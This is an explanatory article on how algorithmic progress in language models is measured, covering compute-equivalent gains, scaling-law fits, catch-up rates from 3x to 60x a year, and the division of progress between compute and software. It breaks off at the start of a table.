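# Are tenfold or hundredfold algorithmic gains left to find in AI? Algorithms compared with compute, data and architecture as drivers of progress

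## The claim, and how an efficiency gain is measured

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict what comes next. Developers then adapt them to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The models have improved a great deal since about 2018, and the usual explanation has four parts: more computing power for training ("compute"), more and better training data, better algorithms, and, since 2024, extra computation that a model does while working out an answer. The transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, is by far the most important of the algorithms.

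Some researchers think this recipe still lacks something. The strong form of the claim is that a few algorithmic discoveries remain, each of which would raise efficiency by a factor of 10 or even 100, and that whoever finds one can add it to everything the field already does. If that is right, a laboratory that finds one could spend $10 million to train a model that costs its rivals $100 million or $1 billion. Otherwise, further progress has to come from chips, data and the gradual accumulation of small improvements. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) presents four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In these scenarios, a lack of major algorithmic breakthroughs is one possible cause of a stall, and significant breakthroughs contribute to the fastest progress. Experts have reached little consensus on which scenario is likely.

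### What goes into a training run

A neural network is a very long calculation containing adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a stretch of text. The training program then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Later stages, together called post-training, shape the model with worked examples or with rewards for good answers.

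Pretraining aims to reduce a model's loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it one tenth has a loss of 2.30. The loss cannot reach zero, because nobody can predict human writing perfectly.

The cost of pretraining follows from a rule of thumb:

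C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about 4 more, which gives the 6 in the formula. So a model with 10 billion parameters that trains on 200 billion tokens needs 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹¹ = 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. A chip that sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take most of a year to train it, and a thousand such chips would take about eight hours. The rule ignores some of the work that a transformer does on long texts. For networks that use only some of their parameters for each token, N must count only the active ones.

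The formula does not measure how good the algorithm is. Two teams can spend the same 1.2 × 10²² FLOP and finish with different losses.

The loss a team reaches with a given amount of compute usually follows a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, data and compute. The simplest form is L = E + aC⁻ᵇ, where L is the loss, C is compute, and a and b are fitted constants. E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, and the rest (the reducible loss) shrinks as compute grows. If b were 0.1, for illustration, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the remaining reducible loss by about 21%. Progress by scale is therefore predictable but expensive, because each further cut of that size takes ten times as much compute.

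### Compute as the yardstick for algorithms

An extra ten points on a mathematics test and a slightly lower loss on web text have no common unit. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes training compute as a common unit. Researchers measure a model trained with compute C, apply the improvement and measure again, then estimate the compute C′ that the unimproved method would have needed to do as well. The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain. In the paper's toy example, the improved model performs as well as an unimproved one trained with five times the compute, so the gain is 5.

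Later work turned this single number into a function. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares an old method A with a new method A′ and defines f(C) so that A′ with compute C/f(C) matches the performance of A with compute C. If the old method needs 1.2 × 10²² FLOP to reach some loss and the new one needs 3 × 10²¹, then f is 4 at that point. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) likewise starts from the compute of a baseline model and that of an equally good model that uses less compute. All these definitions measure the horizontal distance between two curves on a graph of performance against compute.

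The multiplier is written f(C) rather than f because the curves may not be parallel. Some gains grow with the size of the training run, as the gain from moving to the transformer seems to have done, and a multiplier for such a gain means little without the compute at which it holds.

The compute-equivalent gain depends on how quickly loss falls with compute, as well as on how much the algorithm lowers the loss. Suppose an algorithm lowers the reducible loss in the illustrative scaling law by 10% at every scale. With b = 0.1, the compute-equivalent gain is (1/0.9)¹⁰, or about 2.9. With b = 0.05, the same improvement in loss gives (1/0.9)²⁰, or about 8.2, because compute lowers the loss more slowly and more of it is needed to match the algorithm. A large multiplier can therefore reflect either a large algorithmic improvement or a modest one in a region where extra compute lowers the loss very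 little.

Researchers also use the efficiency gain to calculate a training run's effective compute, which Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, explains as training compute multiplied by the gain. The result depends on the baseline chosen for comparison. If a run uses 10²⁴ FLOP and its methods are ten times as efficient as the baseline, it counts as 10²⁵ effective FLOP and should perform as well as a 10²⁵ FLOP run using the baseline methods.

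The measured gain also depends on the choice of test. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early method of tuning a model on human demonstrations and preferences. They found a factor above 3,900 at following instructions, above 130 on some other language tests, and no gain on many more. The tuning used about 0.3% as much compute as the original training. They worked from other people's published results, often getting only a lower bound, and say they have little confidence in any single figure. By these estimates, OpenAI achieved a hundredfold gain on some tests years ago, so the more interesting claim is about gains that hold across most of what a model can do.

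### Small, medium and very large discoveries

The best-known statement about the size of individual discoveries comes from *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Amodei describes these discoveries as "compute multipliers", the laboratories' own term. In his made-up example of a scaling curve, a $1 million model solves 20% of some important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. A 2x multiplier halves the cost of reaching each score, so the 40% model costs $5 million and the 60% model $50 million. Amodei says every frontier company regularly finds such multipliers, often small ones (about 1.2x), sometimes medium ones (about 2x) and once in a while very large ones (about 10x).

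Amodei's unit is a little wider than compute-equivalent gain, because it is in dollars and includes ways of running the same calculation more efficiently on the hardware. If engineers rewrite their code so that the chips do useful work at 60% of their peak speed instead of 40%, the bill falls by a factor of 1.5 but the number of FLOP in the run stays the same. Amodei could count that as a multiplier, even though a measurement in FLOP would show no gain.

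Thirteen independent improvements of 1.2x multiply to about 10.7x, and 26 of them to more than 100x, as do seven doublings. So a laboratory can become ten times as efficient without anyone in it having a tenfold idea. "There is 10x left to find" is therefore a much weaker claim than "there is a 10x discovery left to find", since ordinary engineering only has to continue as it has for it to be true. Amodei guesses that the whole field gains about 4x a year, and at that rate a tenfold gain takes about 20 months.

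Multiplying the gains from small improvements assumes that they don't overlap. Two techniques that both steady training, for example, may provide largely the same benefit. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption on small models, using loss as the measure. Multiplying the separate gains of the changes they studied predicted a combined gain of 21.7x over an older type of network, but the measured gain was 7.9x. Thirteen improvements of 1.2x multiply to 10.7x, but they are probably worth less in practice, and nobody knows how much less at the scale of a frontier model.

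There is little public evidence of very large discoveries. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Henry Josephson describes how he and his colleagues searched language-model research from about 2017 on for advances whose benefits appear only at large scale. They credit this group with gains of 10x to 50x or more. Nearly all the advances they found were the transformer and some of its derivatives. Amodei's "once in a while" may be based on results that companies haven't published, but he names none, and outsiders can't check.

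### What would count as a breakthrough

People use the word for at least three things.

One use of an efficiency gain is to reach the same ability with less compute. Compute-equivalent gain measures this saving directly, and the saving determines how soon others can build what only the richest laboratories could build before.

An efficiency gain can also mean more ability from the same compute. If the two performance curves run parallel, this is equivalent to getting the same ability from less compute. A company with a method four times as efficient can cut its bill by three quarters, or keep the bill and get a model that would have cost four times as much. Amodei thinks companies nearly always do the latter, because a smarter model is worth so much to them. But some methods reduce the cost of an existing ability without producing a more capable model. Distillation, which means training a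 small model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes an existing ability much cheaper, but the stronger model must already exist. A 100x gain of that kind would change who can afford today's best abilities but might do little to improve them.

The last is an ability that no amount of compute gave the old method, so a compute multiplier cannot measure it. Suppose an old method's loss can never fall below 2.0 and a new method's can fall to 1.9, and both otherwise follow the illustrative curve with b = 0.1. The new method is then about 6 times as efficient at a loss of 2.5 and about 1,000 times as efficient at 2.1. The old method cannot reach 2.0 with any amount of compute, so the multiplier there is infinite. All these figures come from the same pair of algorithms, so a huge compute-equivalent gain can be a sign that the old method is near the lowest loss it can reach.

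It is hard to show that a method can't do something at any scale, because nobody can test it at every scale. Bengio and colleagues write that algorithmic advances can enable "qualitatively new capabilities", and they describe how models got sharply better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step, whereas increasing the models' size had not brought gradual improvement. This may be a new ability or a very large efficiency gain on one narrow task, and we can't tell which from the observation alone.

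### Who believes it

Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist of OpenAI who now heads Safe Superintelligence, made the most discussed case that AI is still missing ideas. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published in November 2025 as *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he dated the age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He said that a further hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference, but he did not believe it would transform everything, so "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

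He thinks the missing piece is generalization, since current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He argues that evolution could explain human skill at seeing or walking, which it had hundreds of millions of years to build in, but it had no such chance with mathematics or programming. If people learn to program from far less practice than a model needs, they probably have a better way of learning, which would mean that one exists. He also distinguishes efficiency from new ability. A value function, which estimates halfway through a task whether things are going well, would make training more efficient, but one could achieve the same results without it, "just more slowly". He regards poor generalization as the more fundamental problem.

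The argument gives decent support for the existence of a better learner, but no reason to expect it to run efficiently on today's chips. Sutskever allowed that human neurons may do more computing than people suppose, which would make this harder. He did not say how large the gain would be and declined to describe his idea, saying that companies no longer discuss such things freely. His company has raised $3 billion to pursue it. Headlines saying he had declared scaling dead overstated his view. Days later, he wrote on X that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025).

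Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, holds a milder version of the claim. He told Alex Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs" before artificial general intelligence, by which he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of people. He expects them in areas such as continual learning after training, better memory and long-term planning. He leans toward such breakthroughs over scaling alone, though in the same conversation he also saw plenty of headroom in well-known techniques. In an April 2026 interview transcribed on the site Versolexis, he said the returns to scaling were lower than at the start but still very substantial, and predicted a growing advantage for laboratories that can invent new algorithms. In another Versolexis transcript, he says DeepMind splits its effort about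 evenly between scaling and innovation. Like Sutskever, he mostly has new abilities in mind and gives no multiplier for them.

Amodei sounds more content with the current recipe. The blog essay *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes him as saying "We don't see a wall" in March 2026, and takes him to mean reinforcement learning and computation done while a model answers. This doesn't mean he rules out large discoveries, which his own essay treats as an occasional part of normal progress.

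The clearest case for steady small gains comes from outside the laboratories. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes argues that, apart from the transformer and its proper tuning, changes to the core learning algorithm have probably yielded less than 10x in total since 2018, or about 30% a year. He relies heavily on experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, and warns that he wrote quickly and is no expert. He treats reasoning, training on human feedback and the handling of images separately, as important changes that can't sensibly be expressed as efficiency gains. A commenter objected, in *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, that the experiments covered six innovations when the field has produced more than forty, and offered as a counterexample a multiplier above 10x on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. The counterexample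 is limited because it rests on a single benchmark, but the objection about coverage is fair.

Byrnes expects a different kind of AI to replace language models eventually, and to need very little compute. But he doubts that large efficiency gains remain to be found within the present approach. His estimate of under 10x in about eight years and Amodei's of something like 4x every year can't both describe the same quantity. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure includes better data and counts some hardware gains twice.

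## How fast the training compute for a given ability falls

Released models offer a partial check on figures like Amodei's 4x a year. If a 2025 model matches a 2023 model with a tenth of the training compute, the compute needed for that ability has fallen about tenfold in two years. Better data and better algorithms can both contribute to the fall, and comparing finished models can't separate them. Such comparisons therefore estimate software progress, although most of the papers call it algorithmic progress.

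Researchers estimate the rate in two ways. One is to pick a level of ability, find the least compute that had reached it by each date, and draw a line through those training runs. The other is to write a formula that predicts a model's ability from its release date and its size or compute, fit it to many models, and calculate the rate from the fitted constants. Anson Ho, who has used both, calls them "lines on a graph" and "fancy statistics" in a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI. Drawing a line requires fewer assumptions but often relies on a handful of models. A formula can be fitted to hundreds, but the estimated rate will be wrong if the formula has the wrong form.

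### One ability level over seven years

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020), both then at OpenAI, measured how much compute it took to train different networks to match AlexNet at image recognition. AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the current wave of interest in neural networks, had the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of the test pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection. Hernandez and Brown retrained a series of later networks, mostly from public code, until each matched that score. They calculated the training compute by multiplying the FLOP per picture by the number of pictures in one pass through the data and by the number of passes the network needed.

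By 2019, the most efficient network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less training compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy. It made 22 times fewer passes through the training data, and each pass used half as much compute. Efficiency had therefore doubled every 16 months, or risen about 1.7x a year. Over the same seven years, Moore's law (the regular improvement of computer chips) gave an 11x gain.

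Hernandez and Brown knew how much compute each result took, which nobody outside the laboratories knows for today's best models. Even so, small choices changed their estimate. AlexNet had almost reached its final score after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and the gain would have been 30x if its makers had stopped there. Hernandez and Brown also used a smoother schedule for shrinking the adjustments made during training, which often made the later networks look 2 to 4 times more efficient at reaching AlexNet's score without meaningfully changing their final accuracy.

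### A formula for 231 language models

Retraining a decade of language models would be expensive, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, worked mainly from published results. They collected losses on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, and on Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They found 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with enough information to use.

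Their starting point is a scaling law that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

As before, L is the loss, E its irreducible part, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model being too small, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on too little text. A and B set the size of these losses, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

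Nothing in this law depends on the date. Ho and colleagues added it by supposing that models make better use of their parameters and data every year:

N_eff = N · e^(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and α′ and β′ are yearly growth rates. If parameter efficiency has doubled since the reference year, a model with 1 billion parameters counts as having 2 billion. Putting effective parameters and effective data into the scaling law gives the augmented version:

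L = E + (A/N^α) · e^(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) · e^(−β_year(Y − Y₀))

Each penalty now shrinks both as developers train bigger models on more text and as time passes. For each penalty, the fit estimates how fast it falls each year at a fixed size (α_year or β_year) and how fast it falls as size grows (α or β). Dividing the first by the second gives the rates of progress, α′ = α_year/α and β′ = β_year/β. Training compute is about 6ND, so effective compute grows at the sum of these two rates.

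As a made-up example, suppose both exponents are 0.1 and both yearly coefficients are 0.05. Then α′ and β′ are each 0.5, so effective compute grows by a factor of e¹, or about 2.7, every year, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.3 months.

The real result was very close to that. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and tested how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Their preferred version drops E, which could not be estimated precisely from the data. It gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This equals a gain of 2.7x per year, with a range of about 1.8x to 6.3x, and people usually round it to 3x. Epoch AI has since updated the data, which kept the central figure at 3x but widened the interval to 1.5x to 64x.

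The paper also contains a much bigger number. From 2014 to 2023, it says, software progress did as much for performance as 22,000 times more compute would have done. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation, and it amounts to 3x a year compounded for nine years. With the preferred halving time of 8.4 months, the same nine years would give only about 7,400x. Nowhere in the data did they see a gain of 22,000x, or even 10,000x. (Gundlach and colleagues later attributed most of a gain of this size to two changes, the transformer being one.)

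The fit also cannot establish whether gains depend on scale, because versions in which the exponents change over time predicted the held-out models almost as well as the preferred version, in which they stay fixed. In its own summary of the work, Epoch AI warns against using the formula to predict how good a small training run could be today.

### Whitfill's objection

In the augmented scaling law, all models published on the same date have equally good algorithms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, finds this hard to believe, since it would mean that Anthropic, xAI and a university department all had equally good algorithms in 2025. Differences in quality would bias the estimates little if they were random, but a laboratory decides how much compute and data to use after seeing how well its methods work in small tests, so quality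 and scale are probably correlated.

If better-funded laboratories have both more data and better methods, the published figures understate the rate of progress. These laboratories' models do well partly because of their methods, but the fit has no measure of them and attributes their effect to the data. The estimated β is then too high, and because the rate of progress is β_year divided by β, the estimated rate is too low.

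The bias could also run the other way. A laboratory with excellent methods might take the lead with a modest training run and see no reason to pay for a larger one, while a weaker rival spends heavily to keep up. Scale would then look less useful than it is, so the estimate of β would be too low and the estimate of the rate too high. Whitfill thinks it is hard to know which pattern dominates.

The error could be large in either direction. Whitfill ran simulations with the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data and a true rate of 45% a year. The standard method estimated 16.5% when scale and hidden quality had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The size of these errors depends on how much Whitfill assumed the laboratories differ, and Whitfill cautions against taking them too seriously.

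One piece of evidence suggests that the published rate is too high. In experiments that hold the algorithm fixed and vary only scale, β is about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit to published models puts it at about 0.04. If the experimental value is right and nothing else changes, the true exponential growth rate is about one-ninth of the published one, so 3x a year would become about 1.13x a year.

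In the 2026 newsletter, Anson Ho calls the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. The paper had attributed the low exponent to the scale of the models in its data. Whitfill offers the factor of nine only as a first-pass estimate.

That factor is probably too big, because the two exponents don't quite measure the same thing. The 0.37 comes from a formula with an irreducible loss, E, so it describes how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks. The preferred version in Ho and colleagues' paper leaves out E, so its exponents describe the whole loss, including the part that never shrinks, and are smaller for that reason alone. This lowers β_year as well as β, and the two effects largely cancel in the ratio, which fits the paper's finding that leaving out E barely changes the halving time. Replacing β with 0.37 while keeping the old β_year therefore overcorrects. Whitfill's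 basic point still holds. A statistical fix would need something that changed how much compute laboratories used without changing the quality of their methods, while experiments avoid the problem altogether.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A low loss on old Wikipedia articles is weak evidence that a model can write software. Benchmarks (standard tests of ability) are closer to what people care about, but models now reach the top of most of them within months or a few years, so each gives only a short record of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many of these short records into a long one. It uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to estimate an ability for every model and a difficulty for every benchmark. A model should score about 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its ability. Exam boards use similar statistics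 to compare students who took different exams.

They then related ability to training compute:

C = k log F + b

C is a model's ability, F is its training compute in FLOP, k is how much ability increases with compute, and b is the quality of the software. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

To get k, Ho and colleagues looked only at families of models that a developer trained at several sizes with the same recipe. Within a family the methods don't vary, so hidden differences in quality can't distort the slope. This answers much of Whitfill's objection, but it leaves very little data. Only three families qualified, all from Meta (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), with four models in each. Their average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x a year.

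The LLaMA 2 slope alone gives an estimate of 4x, and the LLaMA 3.1 slope alone gives 20x. With each family's statistical uncertainty included, the range is 1x to 50x. The paper treats LLaMA 3.1 as less reliable than the others but finds no strong reason to exclude it.

They also estimated k from every model with a compute figure, which adds far more data but reintroduces the selection problem. This gave 2.7x or 3.5x a year, depending on which models count as the frontier. They expected this estimate to be lower, because larger runs also tended to use better methods and the fit attributes the resulting gains to compute. The main analysis excludes distilled models because they benefit from the compute used to train a stronger model. Including them changed little, giving a rate of 5x a year. The main sample may contain some anyway, because developers often don't disclose distillation.

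In an appendix to the same paper, Ho and colleagues again drew trend lines, tracing how the least compute used to reach each of ten overlapping bands of ability fell over time. The yearly reductions ranged from 2x to 400x, with a median of about 10x. A pair of models shows how this method can mislead. OpenAI's GPT-5, released about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate held for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. More likely, Grok 4 just used more compute than that level required.

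### Catching up and moving ahead

A government worried about dangerous abilities wants to know the rate of catch-up progress, which determines how soon other people could reproduce today's best model cheaply. That rate may differ from the rate of frontier progress, which a leading laboratory wants to know so it can predict how much new methods will improve its next model.

Frontier progress is very hard to measure, because we would need to know how well the methods of 2018 would do with the compute of 2026, and nobody has done those training runs. Catch-up progress can be measured from release dates, test scores and compute estimates. It could well be faster than frontier progress, since followers can train on the leader's outputs and know the goal is reachable.

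Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, measured catch-up progress for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. He used Epoch AI's compute estimates, with a few corrections, and measured ability with an Artificial Analysis index that averages ten benchmarks. He set thresholds five points apart on the index. For each threshold, he fitted a line to the first model to reach it and every later model that reached it with less compute than any before.

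The median rate across thresholds was 16x a year. Weighting the thresholds by how much Scher trusted each one gave 57x, which he rounds to 60x. The rates for individual thresholds vary enormously. At a score of 20 or more, eight models spread over more than two years gave 8.6x a year. At 45 or more, six models within seven months gave about 30,000x a year. When Scher removed one model at a time, the rate for a score of 10 or more ranged from 1.2x to about 10,000,000x a year.

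Comparing two models from Alibaba's Qwen series shows a fast fall without a fitted line. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B beat it with about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, an elevenfold reduction that would reach about 47-fold if that rate held for a year. But the newer model is a reasoning model, which uses more compute to answer. It produced about 60 million tokens on the index's tests, against 8.5 million for the older one, so some of the compute had moved from training to use.

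Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected in the comments that the result came mostly from two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose makers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher recalculated without them. The median stayed at 16x and the weighted average fell only to 44x, and Shah withdrew the claim. He still thought the method overestimated catch-up progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks and test questions leak into training data, but he agreed that 3x a year was too low.

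Scher's and Shah's forecasts ended up closer than their argument suggests. In September 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored about 66 on the index after about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Scher predicted that a year later, the model that reached 65 with the least training compute would need about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a fall of 20x. Shah forecast 3 × 10²³, a fall of about 13x, although he warned that this number would overstate catch-up progress as he understands it.

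### Comparing the estimates

| Estimate | What it measures | Evidence | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet | Networks from 2012–2019, mostly retrained | 1.7x (44x in total) | None given |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss on two kinds of text, pretraining only | 231 models, 2012–2023 | About 3x | 1.8x–6.3x as published; 1.5x–64x with updated data |
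| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Ability across 38 benchmarks | Scaling slope from 12 LLaMA models | About 6x | 1x–50x |
| Scher | Catch-up on an index of ten benchmarks | About 80 models, 2023–2025 | 16x (median) to 57x (weighted) | Overall guess 20x; 80% interval 2x–200x |
| Amodei | The whole field, in dollars | Informal guess, 2025 | About 4x | None given |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho) | All training, including post-training | Judgement from the literature, 2026 | About 10x | 80% interval 2x–50x |

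The newsletter's survey also lists an estimate of 3x, with an interval of 2x to 40x, from a statistical model by Whitfill and two colleagues. The main disagreement is between methods. Fitted formulas mostly give 3x to 6x, while lines drawn through the models that reached a given ability with the least training compute give 10x or more. Part of the gap is real, because some of those models learned from stronger ones. Later data also covers more post-training, which the 2024 paper deliberately left out.

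Part of the estimated fall is probably error, and drawing trend lines tends to make the estimate too high. Outsiders have to estimate the compute of most recent models, and the method picks whichever model appears to have used the least, so a single underestimate can set the trend. An early version of Scher's analysis gave around 200x because the compute figures for a couple of models were wrong. The index he used also favors recent kinds of task, such as using software tools, which hardly anyone trained models for in 2023. Old models do badly on it, so the improvement since then looks larger than it would on tests from their own time.

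*The Price of Progress* (2025), another study by Gundlach and colleagues, provides a rough check using prices. It found that the cost of running models through a benchmark fell 5x to 10x a year for a fixed level of performance. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware and including only open models to limit the effect of competition, it estimated that software efficiency improved about 3x a year. Running a model is not the same as training one, but Scher counts this as a small reason to doubt rates of 20x to 60x.

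Anson Ho's estimate of 10x a year is a personal judgement that he says might change from day to day. In its favour, he notes that several methods agree on a rate of at least a few times a year. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with the same amount of training compute, which implies a gain of 2x to 5x a year. But he finds 10x a year hard to believe over longer periods. DeepSeek-V3 came almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it would be about a million times more efficient, although the two designs don't look very different. He suspects that better data accounts for most of the gain and that some algorithmic changes helped more as training runs grew, but he admits that this may not fully explain a gain that large.

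If he is right about data, software as a whole could improve this fast even if Byrnes's much lower estimate for the core learning algorithm is correct.

### What depends on the number

No estimate since then has settled the question. Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, *AI software progress*, runs to September 2026, but the entries after Ho's newsletter cover other matters, such as how much AI helps programmers at OpenAI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), written in October at the research organisation GovAI, takes the rate from earlier studies and notes that they disagree by an order of magnitude. The paper models whether AI systems that do AI research could keep speeding up progress without more chips or people. They did so in 49% of all simulations, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with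 the fastest. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

The rate also matters for rules that apply only to training runs above a certain amount of compute. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites a range of 3x to 60x a year and notes that any such threshold would have to fall over time. A model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take about 10²⁴ in two years at 3x a year, but less than 3 × 10²¹ at 60x. A regulator could plausibly keep up with the 3x rate. Catch-up progress is the right measure for this purpose, which makes the higher estimates more relevant, but the 60x rate comes from a short, noisy period and is a poor basis for projecting far ahead.

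*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows roughly 10x a year, by multiplying yearly gains of 1.5x from hardware, 2.5x from spending and about 3x from algorithms. It cites Hernandez and Brown among its sources for the 3x, although their result is 1.7x a year. It also mentions a newer estimate of 6x a year, which would raise the product to more than 22x, and describes 10x as conservative.

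A multiplication like that assumes software progress would continue at the same speed if compute stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains why it might not. Researchers usually calculate software progress as whatever improvement compute doesn't explain, just as economists calculate technological progress as the growth that workers and machines don't explain. If new algorithms help mainly in large training runs, this method attributes their whole benefit to software, even though the gain would not have appeared without the extra compute. In the paper's extreme example, training compute sets a ceiling on an algorithm's benefits. If compute were frozen, ability in that example would eventually stop rising however good the algorithms became, whereas in the formulas behind the 3x and the 6x it would keep rising at the same rate.

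## How much of the progress comes from more compute

A similar problem arises when researchers divide past progress between compute and everything else, because some of the improvement needed both. Suppose an old model scores 20 points on a test. Ten times the compute would raise its score to 40, better algorithms would raise it to 30, and both together would raise it to 70. Of the 50 points gained, compute alone accounts for 20 and algorithms alone for 10, while the other 20 require both.

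One common solution is a Shapley decomposition, a method from game theory for dividing what partners earn jointly. It averages each change's contribution over the orders in which the changes could have happened. If compute comes first, it adds 20 points and the algorithms then add 30. If the algorithms come first, they add 10 and compute then adds 40. On average, compute adds 30 points and the algorithms add 20, so their shares of the progress are 60% and 40%.

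This gives algorithms and compute half of the joint gain each, which is only a convention. In the example, the algorithms' share of the progress is 40%, but without the extra compute they would have delivered only 10 of the 50 points, or 20%.

### 809 models and one test

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their main measure is the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, with a correction for lucky guesses. They fitted this equation:

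ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + period + developer + model

Here y is the score and C is training compute, calculated as 6ND. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which can keep rising as the score approaches 100%. The period term captures progress that all developers shared, in three periods of nine months to a year. The developer term, the "secret sauce" of the title, captures how much better one company's models do than another's with the same compute in the same period. The model term captures whatever the other terms don't explain.

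The fitted β is 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds by e^0.79, or 2.2. That would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%. Dividing any other term by β converts it to powers of ten of compute. The term for the last period is 0.69 higher than the term for the first, so shared progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or 7.5. The middle period's term was already 0.70 higher than the first, so on these estimates all the shared progress came by the middle period, but the uncertainties are too wide to conclude that it then stopped.

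Developers differ by more than that. Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers' models, and DeepSeek's used it 2.3 times as efficiently. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too uncertain to show an advantage. Efficiency also varies widely within companies. After adjusting for developer and period, a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. That is, for example, the difference between scoring 66% and 35%. The multiplier looks so large partly because scores rise slowly as compute increases.

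Including the developer terms partly addresses Whitfill's objection to comparisons of published models. The terms keep a laboratory's lasting advantages from distorting the estimated effect of compute, but improvements in a laboratory's methods over time can still distort it.

### Why the same study gives both 88% and 32%

Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute 77% of the performance of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88% of the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last. Yet compute accounts for only 32% of the variation in performance across all 809 models.

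The 77% and 88% figures break down a single model's performance, while the 32% figure concerns differences between models. If every laboratory used the same amount of compute, compute would explain none of the differences between their models, but it could still explain most of what each model can do.

The 32% is a Shapley share, and it rises to 45% when the sample includes only ten major developers. In the full sample, 47% of the variation remains unexplained, partly because many of the 809 models are variants of one another. The public leaderboard that supplied most of the data had 770 models built on 211 base models. A variant usually counts as having the same training compute as its base, so compute can't explain why two such variants score differently.

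The 88% has a different weakness. It is a share of one model's performance, and that share depends on the starting amount of compute. The published coefficients reproduce both the 77% and the 88% if the starting amount is about 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is tiny for a language model. Starting at 10²¹ FLOP would lower them to about 62% and 84%.

Breaking down the change between two models avoids this problem. The table shows how much each term contributed to the change in log-odds from one best model to the next, and from an early model that scored at least 15% to the smallest later one from a major developer. The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.

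| | Best model | Smallest model scoring at least 15% |
|---|---|---|
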